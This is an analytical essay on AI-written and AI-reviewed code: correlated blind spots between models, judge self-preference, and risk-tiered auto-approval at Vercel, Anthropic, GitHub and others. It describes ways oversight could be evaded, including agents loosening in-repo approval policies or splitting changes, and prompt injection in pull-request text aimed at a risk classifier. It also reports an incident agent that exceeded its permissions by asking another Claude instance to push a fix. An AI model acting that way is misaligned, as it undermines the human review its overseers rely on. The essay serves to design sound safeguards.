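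These percentages aren't values of r, because they leave out how often both models are wrong. They still matter for review, because a judge that would give the same wrong answer will mark it as correct. Kim and colleagues tested this by using a company's best model to grade other models. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially its own company's. It underrated more accurate ones, because it couldn't credit correct answers to questions it had got wrong. A weak reviewer of a strong author might therefore refuse good changes as well as pass bad ones.

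Coming from the same company explained surprisingly little of the agreement between models. After controlling for accuracy and other features, it added about two percentage points on the smaller leaderboard and seven on the larger. More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even when they came from different companies. A team that buys the best model from each of two vendors may therefore get less independence than it hopes for.

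*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that AI judges gave higher scores to models that behaved more like them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. The relationship remained after the analysis controlled for accuracy, so differences in accuracy don't fully explain the scores.

*Beyond the Surface* (2025) defines self-preference bias as the tendency of models to favour their own responses when they act as judges. For code, a judge's verdicts can be compared with test results. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) scores each verdict as 1 for approval or 0 for rejection, subtracts the test result (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure), and averages the differences. A positive average means the judge is too lenient. A judge can average zero and still be useless, because approving a broken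 program and rejecting a working one cancel out.

The bias seems to come partly from style. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), models chose between two solutions to short Python problems without being told which model wrote each one. When the other solution was DeepSeek's, Claude favoured its own code by 11.8 percentage points more than a neutral judge did. But when only one solution had a docstring, a short description at the top of a function, Claude picked the documented one 84% of the time. It showed no preference for its own work over Gemini's, which is also well documented, and DeepSeek preferred the other model's solution in every pairing. Claude's preference disappeared once the experimenters removed the differences in surface style.

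So a team could probably remove much of this bias by stripping comments and standardising the layout before review. That wouldn't help with a mistake that both models make for other reasons, such as leaving out CONCURRENTLY.

### AI reviews of AI-written code

Belozerov, Barclay and Sami (2025), in *Secure Coding with AI*, tested reviewers on code from real conversations between developers and ChatGPT. They scanned 2,315 files with four automatic tools, checked the warnings by hand, and confirmed 56 vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that an attacker could exploit. People had supplied the code for 25 of these and GPT models had written the other 31. They then asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 to find and fix the problems. The journal *Empirical Software Engineering* has published the study, as its researchers note in *Can AI find and repair insecure code?*

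The results by origin were:

| Reviewer | Found in people's code | Found in GPT-written code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 22 of 25 (88%) | 26 of 31 (84%) |
| GPT-5 | 21 of 25 (84%) | 23 of 31 (74%) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 19 of 25 (76%) | 26 of 31 (84%) |

Belozerov and colleagues write that all the models did slightly better on people's code, but their figures show that Claude did better on GPT-written code. Both GPT models did worse on GPT-written code, and this contrast with Claude would be expected if models in the same family share blind spots. The evidence is much too weak to establish that, because each gap comes down to about three vulnerabilities or fewer, and the two groups contain different flaws, so one group may have been harder. In an earlier round in 2024, GPT-4o found 8 of 10 vulnerabilities in people's code and 10 of 22 in GPT-written code, which is a larger gap, but the comparison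 has the same weakness.

The study's item-by-item results are more useful because they can be used to calculate the correlation between reviewers. GPT-5 missed 12 of the 56 vulnerabilities, and Claude Opus missed 11, including 7 that GPT-5 also missed. Both therefore missed 12.5% of the vulnerabilities, compared with the 4.2% expected if their misses were independent, and the correlation (r) is about 0.51. Claude missed 20% of all the vulnerabilities but 58% of those GPT-5 missed. These results are very close to the middle row of the table for two checkers that each miss 20%.

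Using a reviewer from a different company made little difference here. Of GPT-5's 12 misses, Claude Opus found five and GPT-4.1, from the same company as GPT-5, found four. With only 12 cases, Claude's true rate of finding GPT-5's misses could be roughly 15% to 72%. A few entries also look like duplicates, but leaving them out gives nearly the same proportion. These results show the correlation between two reviewers of the same code, which may differ from the correlation between an author and a reviewer.

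An experiment in *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance* (2026) suggests why AI authors and reviewers might miss the same problems. Models repairing insecure code did best where there is one standard replacement, such as a stronger function for storing passwords. They did worst where the safe version needs an addition that they have to think of, and those were also the cases where they had written the least secure code. A missing CONCURRENTLY is this kind of omission, and the line looks correct without it.

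Models seem to share such habits across generations too. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) uses 600 coding tasks, each chosen because earlier models tended to produce the same class of defect on it. A Claude model that was not used to select the tasks produced the task's usual class of defect on 62.8% of them. A class is much broader than a single mistake, so this is evidence of shared habits, not identical errors.

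The best figures on models reviewing their own code are old. *Can You Really Trust Code Copilots?* (2025) reports that Claude 3 recognised 77% of the vulnerabilities in code it had generated, and GPT-4o 63%. A team needs to know detection rates like these, but without the same models' results on other code, we can't tell how much the shared authorship lowered them. *SecReason* (2026) adds that failed self-reviews sometimes address unrelated risks and miss the real vulnerability, so a colleague who saw only the review might think it was thorough.

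Fixes made after a review also need checking. In *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026), four Claude models wrote Python programs, a separate model and two automatic scanners looked for vulnerabilities, and the model that wrote each program then fixed it. The fixes introduced new vulnerabilities in 15–22% of cases. Opus 4.8 wrote the safest first drafts, but the pipeline left the fewest problems when Sonnet 4.6 wrote and fixed the code. A team that chooses its author and reviewer by their individual scores may therefore not get the best pair.

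### Ways to lower the correlation

Supporters of AI review can accept these findings and reply that the reviewer doesn't have to be a copy of the author. A team can start the reviewer with a fresh context, require several reviewers to agree, use another vendor's model, or test the change against real data.

A fresh context should help most with assumptions that the author picked up while working. The developer at Tech Trenches saw a second instance of the same model catch a serious flaw, but none of the experiments above compares a fresh reviewer with one that has the author's history. In Nogueira and colleagues' single-model groups, the programs were separate attempts, presumably with no memory of one another, yet grouping them gave only about a quarter of the gain expected from independent programs, so a new session seems to leave the model's own tendencies in place.

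One way to require agreement is a majority vote, but reviewers who share a mistake can outvote one who is right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives an example from outside software. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one of the models was right.

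Requiring unanimous approval lets a single objection block a change, whether the objection is sound or mistaken. If three reviewers each wrongly object to 10% of good changes, independently of one another, together they will block 27% of good changes. In Belozerov and colleagues' study, all three models reported several vulnerabilities in a harmless line that wrote a message to a log. A third reviewer may also catch few problems that the first two miss. GPT-4.1 found only one of the seven vulnerabilities that GPT-5 and Claude Opus had both missed.

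Anthropic's code review product leaves approval to people. To reduce false alarms, some agents look for bugs and then agents verify the findings. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, the company runs the product on nearly all its pull requests, and engineers mark less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. That figure measures only false alarms, and Anthropic gives no count of the bugs the system missed. Verification could add misses if the verifying agents dismiss a correct finding because they share the code author's assumption.

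The most measured approach is to use another vendor's model as the reviewer. This helps, but how much depends heavily on the pair of models. Nogueira and colleagues scored how far two models' failures overlapped beyond chance, with zero meaning no excess. The least correlated pair scored 0.80, and the most correlated pair, whose models came from different companies, scored 2.40. A difference in vendor is therefore a poor guide to independence. A team would learn more by showing each candidate reviewer the pre-merge versions of its author agent's past faulty changes and counting how many the reviewer rejects. The test also needs some good changes, because otherwise a reviewer that rejects everything would get a perfect score.

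Changing a reviewer's instructions is easier than switching vendors, but the effects are less predictable. In *Bias in the Loop* (2026), two small models judged pairs of code samples, and a prompt that rewarded longer answers shifted their preference toward the second sample. Wording can therefore change verdicts, though not necessarily for the better. None of these experiments varies a reviewer's incentives, for example by comparing an agent that must get a release out with one that has no stake in it.

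The argument for testing against real data is the strongest, but its effect has been measured very little. The reviewer only has to see something the author did not, even if both think the same way. The nearest evidence comes from the scanners in Belozerov and colleagues' study, which follow fixed rules. In two files, all three AI models, which came from two companies, missed a flaw that could let an attacker reach files outside the intended folder. Three of the four scanners flagged it both times. The comparison is unfair to the models because the study counted only vulnerabilities that a scanner had found first, but it still shows that a simple rule can catch a flaw that several models miss.

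Tests can miss the same problems the author missed, for example if the agent that wrote the migration also writes its test and builds a table too small to reveal the blocked writes. Running the migration on a recent copy of the live orders table while a script places orders would reveal them, even if no model had anticipated them.

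## Review gates that let an AI approve low-risk changes

A team can let an AI reviewer approve changes where a mistake would do little harm, even when it knows the reviewer shares some of the author agent's blind spots. For example, somebody can correct a wrong word on a help page in a minute. Review boards have long approved routine types of change in advance in a similar way. Risk-tiered approval sorts each pull request by risk, usually with a language model.

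The model acts as a classifier, a program that puts each item into one of a few categories. It reads the diff, often with the title and description, and assigns a risk tier. Automated checks such as tests, builds and AI reviews run as well. The tier then sets how many people must approve. If h(c) is the number of people who have approved change c, and n gives the number each tier requires, the change can merge when

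checks(c) ∧ h(c) ≥ n(tier(c))

The team that builds Claude Code sets n to 0 for low-risk changes, 1 for medium and 2 for high. A low-risk change always meets the second condition, so it can merge as soon as the checks pass. The classifier only estimates how much harm a change could do, so the team relies on the checks to find actual mistakes.

### How a dangerous change gets a low rating

Some dangerous changes get the wrong label. Vercel, a web hosting company, uses a classifier on one of its main repositories, which receives over 400 pull requests a week. According to Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, the classifier rates 92% of security changes and 93% of data-integrity changes as high-risk, so about 8% of security changes get a low rating. If 20 pull requests a week affected security, one or two would get a low rating, and a person would review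 them only if some other rule required it.

Splitting a change can hide its risk even when the risk label on each part is reasonable. Suppose an agent writes a new way to estimate delivery dates and puts it behind a feature flag, a switch that turns code on or off without a new deployment. Vercel counts features behind switched-off flags as low-risk, which makes sense because no customer can reach them. Later somebody turns the flag on, which may take a one-line change, or no code change at all if the switch is on a settings page. Customers then see dates from a calculation that no person has reviewed.

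Splitting a large change can also get it past a size limit. Vercel treats any pull request that changes 100 or more files as high-risk, so the rule would catch a 120-file pull request but not two of 60 files each. An agent may split a change this way without trying to evade the rule, since teams often ask for small pull requests. One remedy is to rate related pull requests as a single change.

Some files look harmless but have wide effects. Vercel includes tests in its low-risk category. Adding a test rarely does harm, but deleting one weakens the checks that every later low-risk change relies on. Agents also take instructions from text files that resemble documentation, such as CLAUDE.md, where a team tells Claude how to work in its repository. One bad line there can affect hundreds of later changes. The most sensitive file of this kind is the approval policy, if it is stored in a repository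 where agents work.

*Auto-approve PRs*, the documentation for Greptile's AI review tool, warns that a change in a sensitive folder can still get a low risk rating if its content looks harmless. Teams can therefore also list paths where every change needs a person's review, whatever it does. Greptile checks both the old and new paths of a renamed file, so an agent can't get around the list by moving the file first.

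### Copilot's path limits

GitHub lets administrators decide which changes are low-risk enough for Copilot to approve. Copilot's approvals have been in public preview since September 2026 and are off by default. Enterprise administrators can keep them off everywhere or let each organisation decide. Organisation administrators can turn them on for some or all of their repositories, or leave the choice to each repository's administrators. Repository administrators can also limit Copilot's approvals to certain file paths, such as those for the help pages. If the author pushes new commits after Copilot approves, GitHub dismisses the approval, as it would a colleague's.

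Even with approvals off, every Copilot review includes an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve. The assessment doesn't count toward the merge requirements, but a team can test Copilot by comparing its assessments for a few weeks with human reviewers' decisions, ideally made before they read Copilot's comment.

A path rule is predictable, and no wording in a pull request can change it. But it treats a corrected typo and a deleted security check the same way if both are in the same file.

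### Vercel's experiment

Vercel wanted to sort changes more finely in its monorepo, a single repository that holds several products, including its marketing site, documentation, sign-up flow and dashboards. Every pull request used to need a person's approval, and the average wait from ready-for-review to merge was 29 hours. Reviewers approved over half of the pull requests without a comment and 18% in under five minutes. Vercel concluded that mandatory review was "already theater". That goes a bit far, because a reviewer who reads a good change carefully may have nothing to add.

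The classifier runs on Google's Gemini and sorts changes into two risk tiers. Changes to authentication, payments, data integrity, security or infrastructure are high-risk and need human review. Changes to the interface, styling, tests and documentation are low-risk, as are refactors, which are meant to reorganise code without altering its behaviour. The classifier must quote lines from the diff before rating a change, so that a reassuring title has less influence on the rating. The 100-file limit overrides the rating, as does a rule that a person must review changes to any path with a code owner.

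Vercel says it tuned the classifier to err toward rating risk too high. But the classifier also defaults to a low rating when it finds no evidence of risk in the code, which could be a problem for a change like the index on the orders table, whose danger doesn't show in the diff.

Vercel introduced the system in three phases. At first the classifier only labelled pull requests, while the team spent about three weeks improving its prompt. Next, an agent posted each label with its reasons, and engineers could mark it as incorrect. In the last phase the agent approved low-risk pull requests itself, and its approval satisfied branch protection. Vercel had decided beforehand to stop if it reverted (undid with a new change) more than 5.1% of pull requests, if rollbacks exceeded 7.2 a week, or if the team turned against the system. Both numerical limits were three times the baseline.

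In the experiment, 671 low-risk pull requests skipped review, and Vercel reverted none of them. It reverted two (0.39%) of the 513 low-risk pull requests that got a review. Vercel concluded that skipping review made no measurable difference.

Nobody assigned pull requests to the two groups at random, though. Engineers could still ask for a review, and the 513 pull requests in the comparison group are 43% of the low-risk total, the same share Vercel gives for voluntary reviews. So that group seems to consist of changes that somebody wanted a second person to look at. The other 671 had passed two filters, the classifier and an engineer who saw no need for a reviewer. A company whose agents open pull requests and never ask for help would lose the second filter.

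The numbers are also small. Vercel calculates that the true revert rate for skipped reviews could be as high as 0.6%, above the 0.39% for reviewed changes. Even if review had no effect, both reverts would have fallen in the reviewed group about one time in five. The 671 are 57% of the low-risk pull requests, so they must be a smaller share of all pull requests than the headline 58%. Vercel describes the 58% as the position "today", so it may come from a later period.

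The best argument for the system may be its effect on the remaining reviews. Reviewers' workload fell from 13 pull requests a week to just over five, and the share of high-risk reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. If the lighter workload caused that rise, tiering could make production safer overall, even with a few bad low-risk changes getting through. Rollbacks also fell, from 2.8 to 1.9 a week, and Vercel traced none of them to an automatically approved change. It traced the only rollback involving an incident to a redirect change that the classifier had rated high-risk and a person had approved.

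The classifier reads text written by the pull request's author, so an attacker can try to hide instructions in it. Vercel strips invisible characters from the text, gives the classifier no tools, and accepts only two ratings as output. First-time contributors never get automatic approval, and a person reviews the pull request if the classifier fails.

An attacker would try to get a dangerous pull request rated low-risk, so Vercel seems wrong to say that a successful attack would, at worst, get one low-risk pull request approved. The code-owner rule would still protect the paths it covers, but a dangerous change elsewhere would only have to pass the automated tests.

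### The Claude Code team's three tiers

The Claude Code team goes further than Vercel by having AI check a change's content as well as its risk. According to Anthropic's 15 October account, as summarised by the Japanese technology site @IT (2026), Claude writes about 90% of the product's code. Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, reports that Claude Tag, an agent in Slack, lands 65% of the team's product engineering pull requests.

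An agent with a fresh context reviews the diff before a pull request opens. Once it opens, several agents look for bugs in parallel, and other agents vote on each finding. A security review runs separately. Any unresolved finding from either review blocks the merge, and so does a failed test.

A classifier then sets the tier. Changes to documentation or wording, internal-only features and additions behind flags are low-risk and need no human approval. Ordinary product changes need one human approval, as do changes to sensitive areas such as the automatic updater and the system prompts (the standing instructions that Claude receives). The riskiest code needs two. A second classifier can still flag a change for human review when the tier doesn't require it, which helps to the extent that the two classifiers make different mistakes. Once merged, new features usually go to Anthropic's own employees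 before the public.

The team wants most pull requests to involve at most one person, who may be the author. That person is a proposer of the change, so any independent decision has to come from the AI reviewers. It isn't clear how often they would stop a bad change. As a rough indication, Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, estimates in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that the company's current automated processes would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service. Those bugs had already got past one process, so they were probably harder than average to find, and the share for all bugs may be higher.

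The team doesn't yet have a circuit breaker, a mechanism that would automatically tighten approvals if reverts or incidents rose. Its engineers want one before they let more changes merge without human approval.

### Fifty rounds overnight

One pull request for an internal command-line tool went through more than 50 rounds of automated review and correction in a single night. To find out why, the team checked the history of the code that the AI reviewer kept flagging. About 59% of it had been there since the first review, so the reviewer had mostly been finding old bugs a few at a time. The corrections presumably introduced the rest.

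The episode shows why one clean review is weak evidence that a change has no bugs. A reviewer that finds only a few of the bugs on each pass may well find none on some pass while several remain, and the change would then merge. The team also found that agents prolong the cycle of review and revision, because an agent acts on even the most trivial comment and each new version triggers another review. A person might just reply that the comment doesn't matter.

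After the team changed its rules for repeat reviews, the share of internal pull requests that passed after a single round of review and correction rose from 65% to 78%, and the share that needed five or more rounds fell from 8.9% to 1.5%. These figures would also improve if the reviewer stopped mentioning old bugs, so the team tests it every day on past pull requests that caused incidents or needed a revert, and tracks how many of the known bugs it catches.

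### What a falling revert rate can hide

Anthropic's main evidence that the process works is that the number of pull requests the Claude Code team merged more than doubled from June to September 2026, while the share reverted fell by more than 40%. ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* reports that the company repeated these figures when it launched a product based on the process, but cautioned that Claude's review is "one layer of a broader process". The figures are Anthropic's own and have no comparison group, and the models, tests and instructions may all have improved over the same months.

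The number of bad changes can rise even when the share of merges that the team reverts falls. If merges doubled and that share fell by 40%, the team would have reverted 20% more changes in total.

A revert also requires somebody to notice the problem and choose that remedy. An error of a few pence in a total may go unnoticed for months. When the team notices a fault, it can switch off the feature's flag or merge a correction instead of reverting. The more features a team puts behind flags, the fewer reverts it will need, even if its code is no better. And there has been less time to notice faults in a change merged in late September than in one merged in June, unless the team tracks each change for the same number of days.

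The mix of changes can shift too. In this invented example, the team reverts 0.5% of minor changes and 3% of ordinary ones in both months:

| Type of change | June: merged | June: reverted | September: merged | September: reverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 200 | 1 | 1,400 | 7 |
| Ordinary | 800 | 24 | 800 | 24 |
| Total | 1,000 | 25 (2.5%) | 2,200 | 31 (1.4%) |

Merges more than double and the share reverted falls by 44%, even though neither type of change has become safer. A team that removes human approval for minor changes should expect some shift towards them, because they become quicker to merge. Anthropic could settle the matter by publishing the revert rate for each tier.

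The size of a pull request also changes over time. *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size*, based on data from customers of the analytics company DX, reports that the median rose from 44 to 72 lines between July 2025 and June 2026. Larger pull requests would probably push the revert rate up, so if the Claude Code team's pull requests also grew, its improvement would be more impressive than it looks. If its agents instead split work into smaller pull requests, the rate would fall even if the code were no more reliable.

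Incidents and downtime are easier to notice than faults that nobody reports. Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day* describes a software company whose merges on its busiest weekdays rose from about 30 to 74. Incidents rose roughly in line with the volume of changes, so each change was about as risky as before, but customers experienced more incidents. Clinton reports that Intercom, another software company, approves 19% of its pull requests automatically, and that its downtime from breaking changes fell by 35% while its deployments doubled. This doesn't show that automatic approval caused the fall, but downtime does measure something that customers experience.

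### Claude Ship

When Anthropic launched Code Review in March 2026, it said the product wouldn't approve pull requests because "that's still a human call", according to ITPro's *Anthropic says ‘code review has become a bottleneck’*. On 23 November, Anthropic introduced Claude Ship, which can approve them.

Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* describes the three parts of Claude Ship. Code Review looks for problems. PR Steward, which is in beta, fixes failing tests, resolves merge conflicts and responds to comments, but can't approve or merge anything. Claude Approvals, also in beta, applies a policy that the team writes in a file in its repository. The policy can let Claude approve routine changes and require a person to approve others. The policy can use Code Review's findings or classifiers that the team describes in ordinary language.

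Claude Approvals becomes active once a connected repository has a policy file on its default branch, though an administrator can disable it. Anthropic advises most customers to start in observe-only mode before they require its approval for merging. *Auto-approval*, the documentation for the review tool cubic, recommends the same kind of trial, along with rules that never allow automatic approval of migrations or other sensitive paths.

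In Anthropic's example, a documentation page had confused a customer about what an administrator's key could do. A product manager asked Claude Tag whether a fix was under way, and Claude Tag opened a pull request with a correction. Code Review found no reason to block it, a documentation reviewer signed off, Claude Approvals passed it, and the change merged that evening. This seems a sensible use of the product, but Claude wrote the correction, reviewed it and applied the policy. If Claude had misunderstood the key's powers, the documentation reviewer would have been the most likely to notice.

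Claude Approvals doesn't fit easily with Anthropic's other advice. Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop*, a guide for engineering teams, states that separation of duties holds only if branch protection requires a person's approval. It therefore advises teams to give every path a human owner and keep the owners' credentials away from agents. A team that follows this advice can use Claude Approvals as an extra check, but if it lets Claude's approval replace a person's, it gives up separation of duties as Anthropic describes it.

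### Who may change the rules

When low-risk changes merge without a person, the people who define "low-risk" have in effect decided on all of them in advance. Anyone who can alter that definition has more power than an ordinary reviewer, because one edit can let through every migration from then on. The four deployments place this power differently:

| Deployment | What lets a change skip human review | Who can alter it |
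|---|---|---|
| Copilot approvals | Settings and permitted file paths | Administrators |
| Vercel | A classifier, with overriding rules for file count and code owners | Apparently the team that runs the classifier |
| Claude Code team | Two classifiers, plus clean automated reviews | Code owners choose which low-risk changes qualify |
| Claude Ship | A policy file on the default branch | Whoever can get a change to that file merged |

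If the policy is a file in the repository, an agent could loosen it in the same pull request that needs the looser policy. Greptile prevents this by reading the policy from the branch that the pull request would merge into, so an edit doesn't apply to the pull request that contains it. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, does the same and asks for a human reviewer if it can't find the earlier version, according to the copy of its documentation published by Tech Dev Notes (2026).

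That protects against a single pull request but not against two in succession. Cursor's policy file, APPROVAL_POLICY.md, has the same extension as many documentation files. Suppose the existing policy lets the AI approve documentation changes. An agent proposes a small clarification to the policy file, the classifier labels it as documentation, and the AI approves it under the old rules. The agent's next pull request then benefits from the new rules. The remedy, as with a list of code owners, is to require a person to approve any change to the file.

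In Cursor's product, policy files in the repository override the risk limits that administrators set elsewhere. Greptile applies whichever is stricter, the file or the dashboard setting, and keeps its definitions of risk outside the repository. Greptile's approach seems safer for a team whose agents can edit most files. But unless an administrator sets a limit, Greptile can approve even critical changes to billing or database migrations, provided its own review is clean.

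The AI reviewer's instructions also need protecting. In Anthropic's guide, a file called REVIEW.md defines which findings count as important and which the AI should leave out. Adding a folder to the exclusions would stop the AI from reporting faults there, even if the approval policy stayed the same.

Some changes to an AI approver, such as a model upgrade, don't appear in a diff. Clinton describes an agent at Anthropic that investigates incidents and has permission only to write documents, post messages and read logs. After a model upgrade, it contacted another Claude instance on its own initiative and asked it to push a fix. A human review gate caught this, but a low-risk tier with no human approval might not have. A new model behind a classifier could likewise rate changes differently even though no files had changed. Whenever the Claude Code team changes its AI reviewer's model, prompt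 or tools, it scores the reviewer again on past faulty pull requests. This is a good precaution, but the set contains only faults that somebody noticed.

The people who maintain the rules also have their own interests. At Vercel, an engineer waiting for a review has a reason to report a rating that is too high, but one that is too low causes no such inconvenience, and changes that skip review merge in a median of half an hour. If a team adjusts its classifier mainly in response to complaints, the ratings will probably drift downwards. Anthropic has people check a sample of its automatic approvals, weighted toward riskier changes, and tests new AI reviewers by trying to get malicious changes past them. Those checks would be more convincing if the people running them weren't also responsible for faster merging.

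Separation of duties therefore has to apply to the policy, the classifier and the reviewer's instructions at least as strictly as it once applied to each change. No agent should be able to alter them, and a person should need a second person's approval to loosen them. This would take a team very little time. In Anthropic's guide, the technical lead adjusts the review setup once a month, and a second person could read that edit in a few minutes. By comparison, Vercel's classifier rates over 400 pull requests a week.

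## What a human approval is worth when agents write the changes

A person's approval of a change protects production only if that person can judge what the change will do. Agents make this harder because they write changes faster than people can read them. GitHub stores the same entry whether the approver spent an hour on the change or only clicked the button.

### Four conditions

A human approval is meaningful if the approver had enough time to examine the change, enough information to judge it, the competence to use that information, and the power to refuse. Three out of four isn't enough:

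meaningful = time ∧ information ∧ competence ∧ refusal

Take the migration that adds an index to the orders table. A database engineer who reviews it for twenty seconds may not notice that the word CONCURRENTLY is missing. If she has an hour but can't find out how many rows the live table holds, she can't tell whether the migration would block writes for a moment or for twenty minutes. A front-end developer with an hour and the row count may not know that building an index blocks writes at all. And an engineer who sees the problem may still approve if her manager has promised customers a faster page by tonight and would overrule her.

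How much time, information and competence a reviewer needs depends on the change, since almost anyone can approve a spelling correction in a few seconds. A team's records show how long a change was open before it was approved, which is the most time the reviewer could have spent reading it, and whether that reviewer ever asks for changes. Information and competence are harder to check, and the best test is probably to ask the reviewer what the change could break.

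### Intent, findings and lines

Reviewers who approve a change may have done quite different work. Some read every line and compare the code with what they know of the system. This is slow, but it can reveal faults that nobody was looking for.

Others check an AI reviewer's findings, as one of Bashi AI's engineers partly did. This removes false alarms but can't catch faults the AI missed. Suppose an AI reviewer flags 80% of faulty changes, and a person upholds 90% of those flags and wrongly dismisses the rest. Together they stop 72% of faulty changes, compared with 80% for the AI alone. If the person also reads the changes the AI passed and spots half of the faulty ones, the total rises to 82%.

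A third group approves the intent of a change, meaning what it is for and whether the general approach is right. Seven Anthropic engineers worked this way on Scion, the system that replaced git (the standard tool for storing versions of code) for the company's main repository. According to Anthropic's account, quoted on the blog Second Thoughts, the team still reviews every change request, but its members "examine the intent of the change as opposed to reading every line of code". All of them rate Claude as better than themselves at writing code, but they often had to tell it "no", for example when it broke one of the system's core constraints or over-engineered a part to meet a hypothetical concern.

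Those refusals suggest that intent review can be a real check, but it depends on the code matching its description. "Add an index so that the order page loads faster" is a good intent, but the code is dangerous because it is missing one word. A team that reviews only for intent therefore needs something else to check the code, and at Anthropic that is largely Claude and automated tests.

### Thirty thousand merges a day

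Anthropic reads less because it merges many more changes than it used to. It merged an average of about 2,500 changes a day in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day in September, according to @IT and Mynavi News, which both take the figures from Anthropic.

If a company merges N changes a day, each review takes m minutes, and a reviewer can read for h hours a day, the number of reviewers it needs is

N·m / (60·h)

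At five minutes each, 30,000 reviews a day take 2,500 hours. That would occupy about 417 full-time reviewers, each reading code for six hours a day. In May, the same standard would have required about 35 people. Those 35 would have had 25 seconds for each of September's merges.

Five minutes is enough to review a typo fix, but not a change like the 922-line one at Bashi AI. If each review took half an hour, the company would need 2,500 reviewers.

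The calculation overstates the problem if many of the merges are tiny, or if they make the same mechanical edit in hundreds of places and one person can approve them as a group. Anthropic's published figures don't show how many of the 30,000 a person reviews. The company is also unusual because, according to Mynavi News, it says its internal use of AI goes far beyond what other companies could realistically pay for.

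@IT reports that Anthropic concentrates its automated tests between merging and deployment, because a queue that locks the whole repository for each merge can't handle thousands of parallel changes. Human review could move there too, since merged code hasn't necessarily reached production, but this wouldn't save much reading. A person approving a deployment of several hundred merged changes would have the same lines to read, with less idea of which change each line belongs to.

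### What reviewers do under the load

The best evidence on how review changes as volume grows comes from a company that sells customer-support software. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests there from January 2024 to April 2026.

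By the end, the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. Review changed accordingly:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A comment written by a person | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

If these shares cover the same period as the growth in volume, the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose by about two thirds, while the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The median reviewer kept writing comments in about three reviews a month, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. A silent approval doesn't prove inattention, because a careful reviewer may find nothing to say, but it seems unlikely that so many more changes had nothing worth mentioning.

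The target may also have made it harder for reviewers to reject changes. A reviewer who rejects a colleague's pull request lowers a number the company has publicly promised to double. He et al. didn't measure whether the target affected anyone's decisions.

Reviewers at this company did scrutinize AI-written changes, though. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those with the company's AI label were no less likely to get a human review. They drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merge. So the decline seems to come mainly from volume, which affected everything in the queue.

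The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly, and authors were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature soon after an AI-labelled change. The lost reviews may have been catching very little, or reverts and quick fixes may be poor measures of what review catches. He and colleagues say they can't rule out that quality suffered. The company may also have labelled its safer changes as AI-written more often.

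Public repositories show a similar mix. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* covers 33,596 agent pull requests in projects with at least 100 stars (GitHub's bookmarks). About 61% had no recorded review, and a person visibly took part in only 16%. In repositories with both agent and human authors, people took part in 30.1% of agent pull requests and 30.8% of human ones, so they don't seem to neglect agents' work in particular. The study counts silent approvals as no review, so people probably read more than these figures suggest.

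People's comments did differ between agent and human pull requests. In those shared repositories, about 26% of their comments on agent pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% on human pull requests. Such an instruction can improve the change, but giving it needn't involve judging whether the change should merge.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looks at the open repositories of 224 organisations that work on AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with AI involvement, but this gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor, so a few prolific people seem to account for it. Human review was least common among "fleet operators", apparently people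 who run many agents at once, where the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

Reviewers may also scrutinize agents' changes less as they review more of them. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tracks 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they left 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Over the same period in the same repositories, approval of human pull requests fell and the typical size of agents' pull requests stayed flat, so a general relaxation of standards or a shift to smaller changes wouldn't explain the result. But reviewers may have learned which tasks agents do well and stopped giving them the others, which would have left less to object to.

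Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. Most of the evidence for it in code review comes from other fields. Jarmak relies on a pathology experiment for the effect of time pressure, and acknowledges that the setting isn't software review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites research showing that people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it. This matters for agents that repeatedly ask permission to run commands, especially since a command's effects may never appear in the diff. The paper also cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Those users may have shifted their attention to moments when something looked wrong, which is reasonable if they can recognize those moments.

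Some evidence points the other way. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on human code. More rounds could mean closer scrutiny or worse code. Settling this would require planting known faults in agents' changes and counting how many reviewers catch, with and without time pressure, which none of these code review studies did.

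### When an AI reads the change first

At the company that He and colleagues studied, an AI now reviews most changes, so a person often sees a change after the AI has assessed it. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, analysed how such arrangements could go wrong. They modelled a generic AI laboratory that uses coding agents internally, drawing on laboratories' published safety frameworks, system cards and risk reports. They then applied to this model the methods that engineers use to find hazards in aircraft and nuclear plants.

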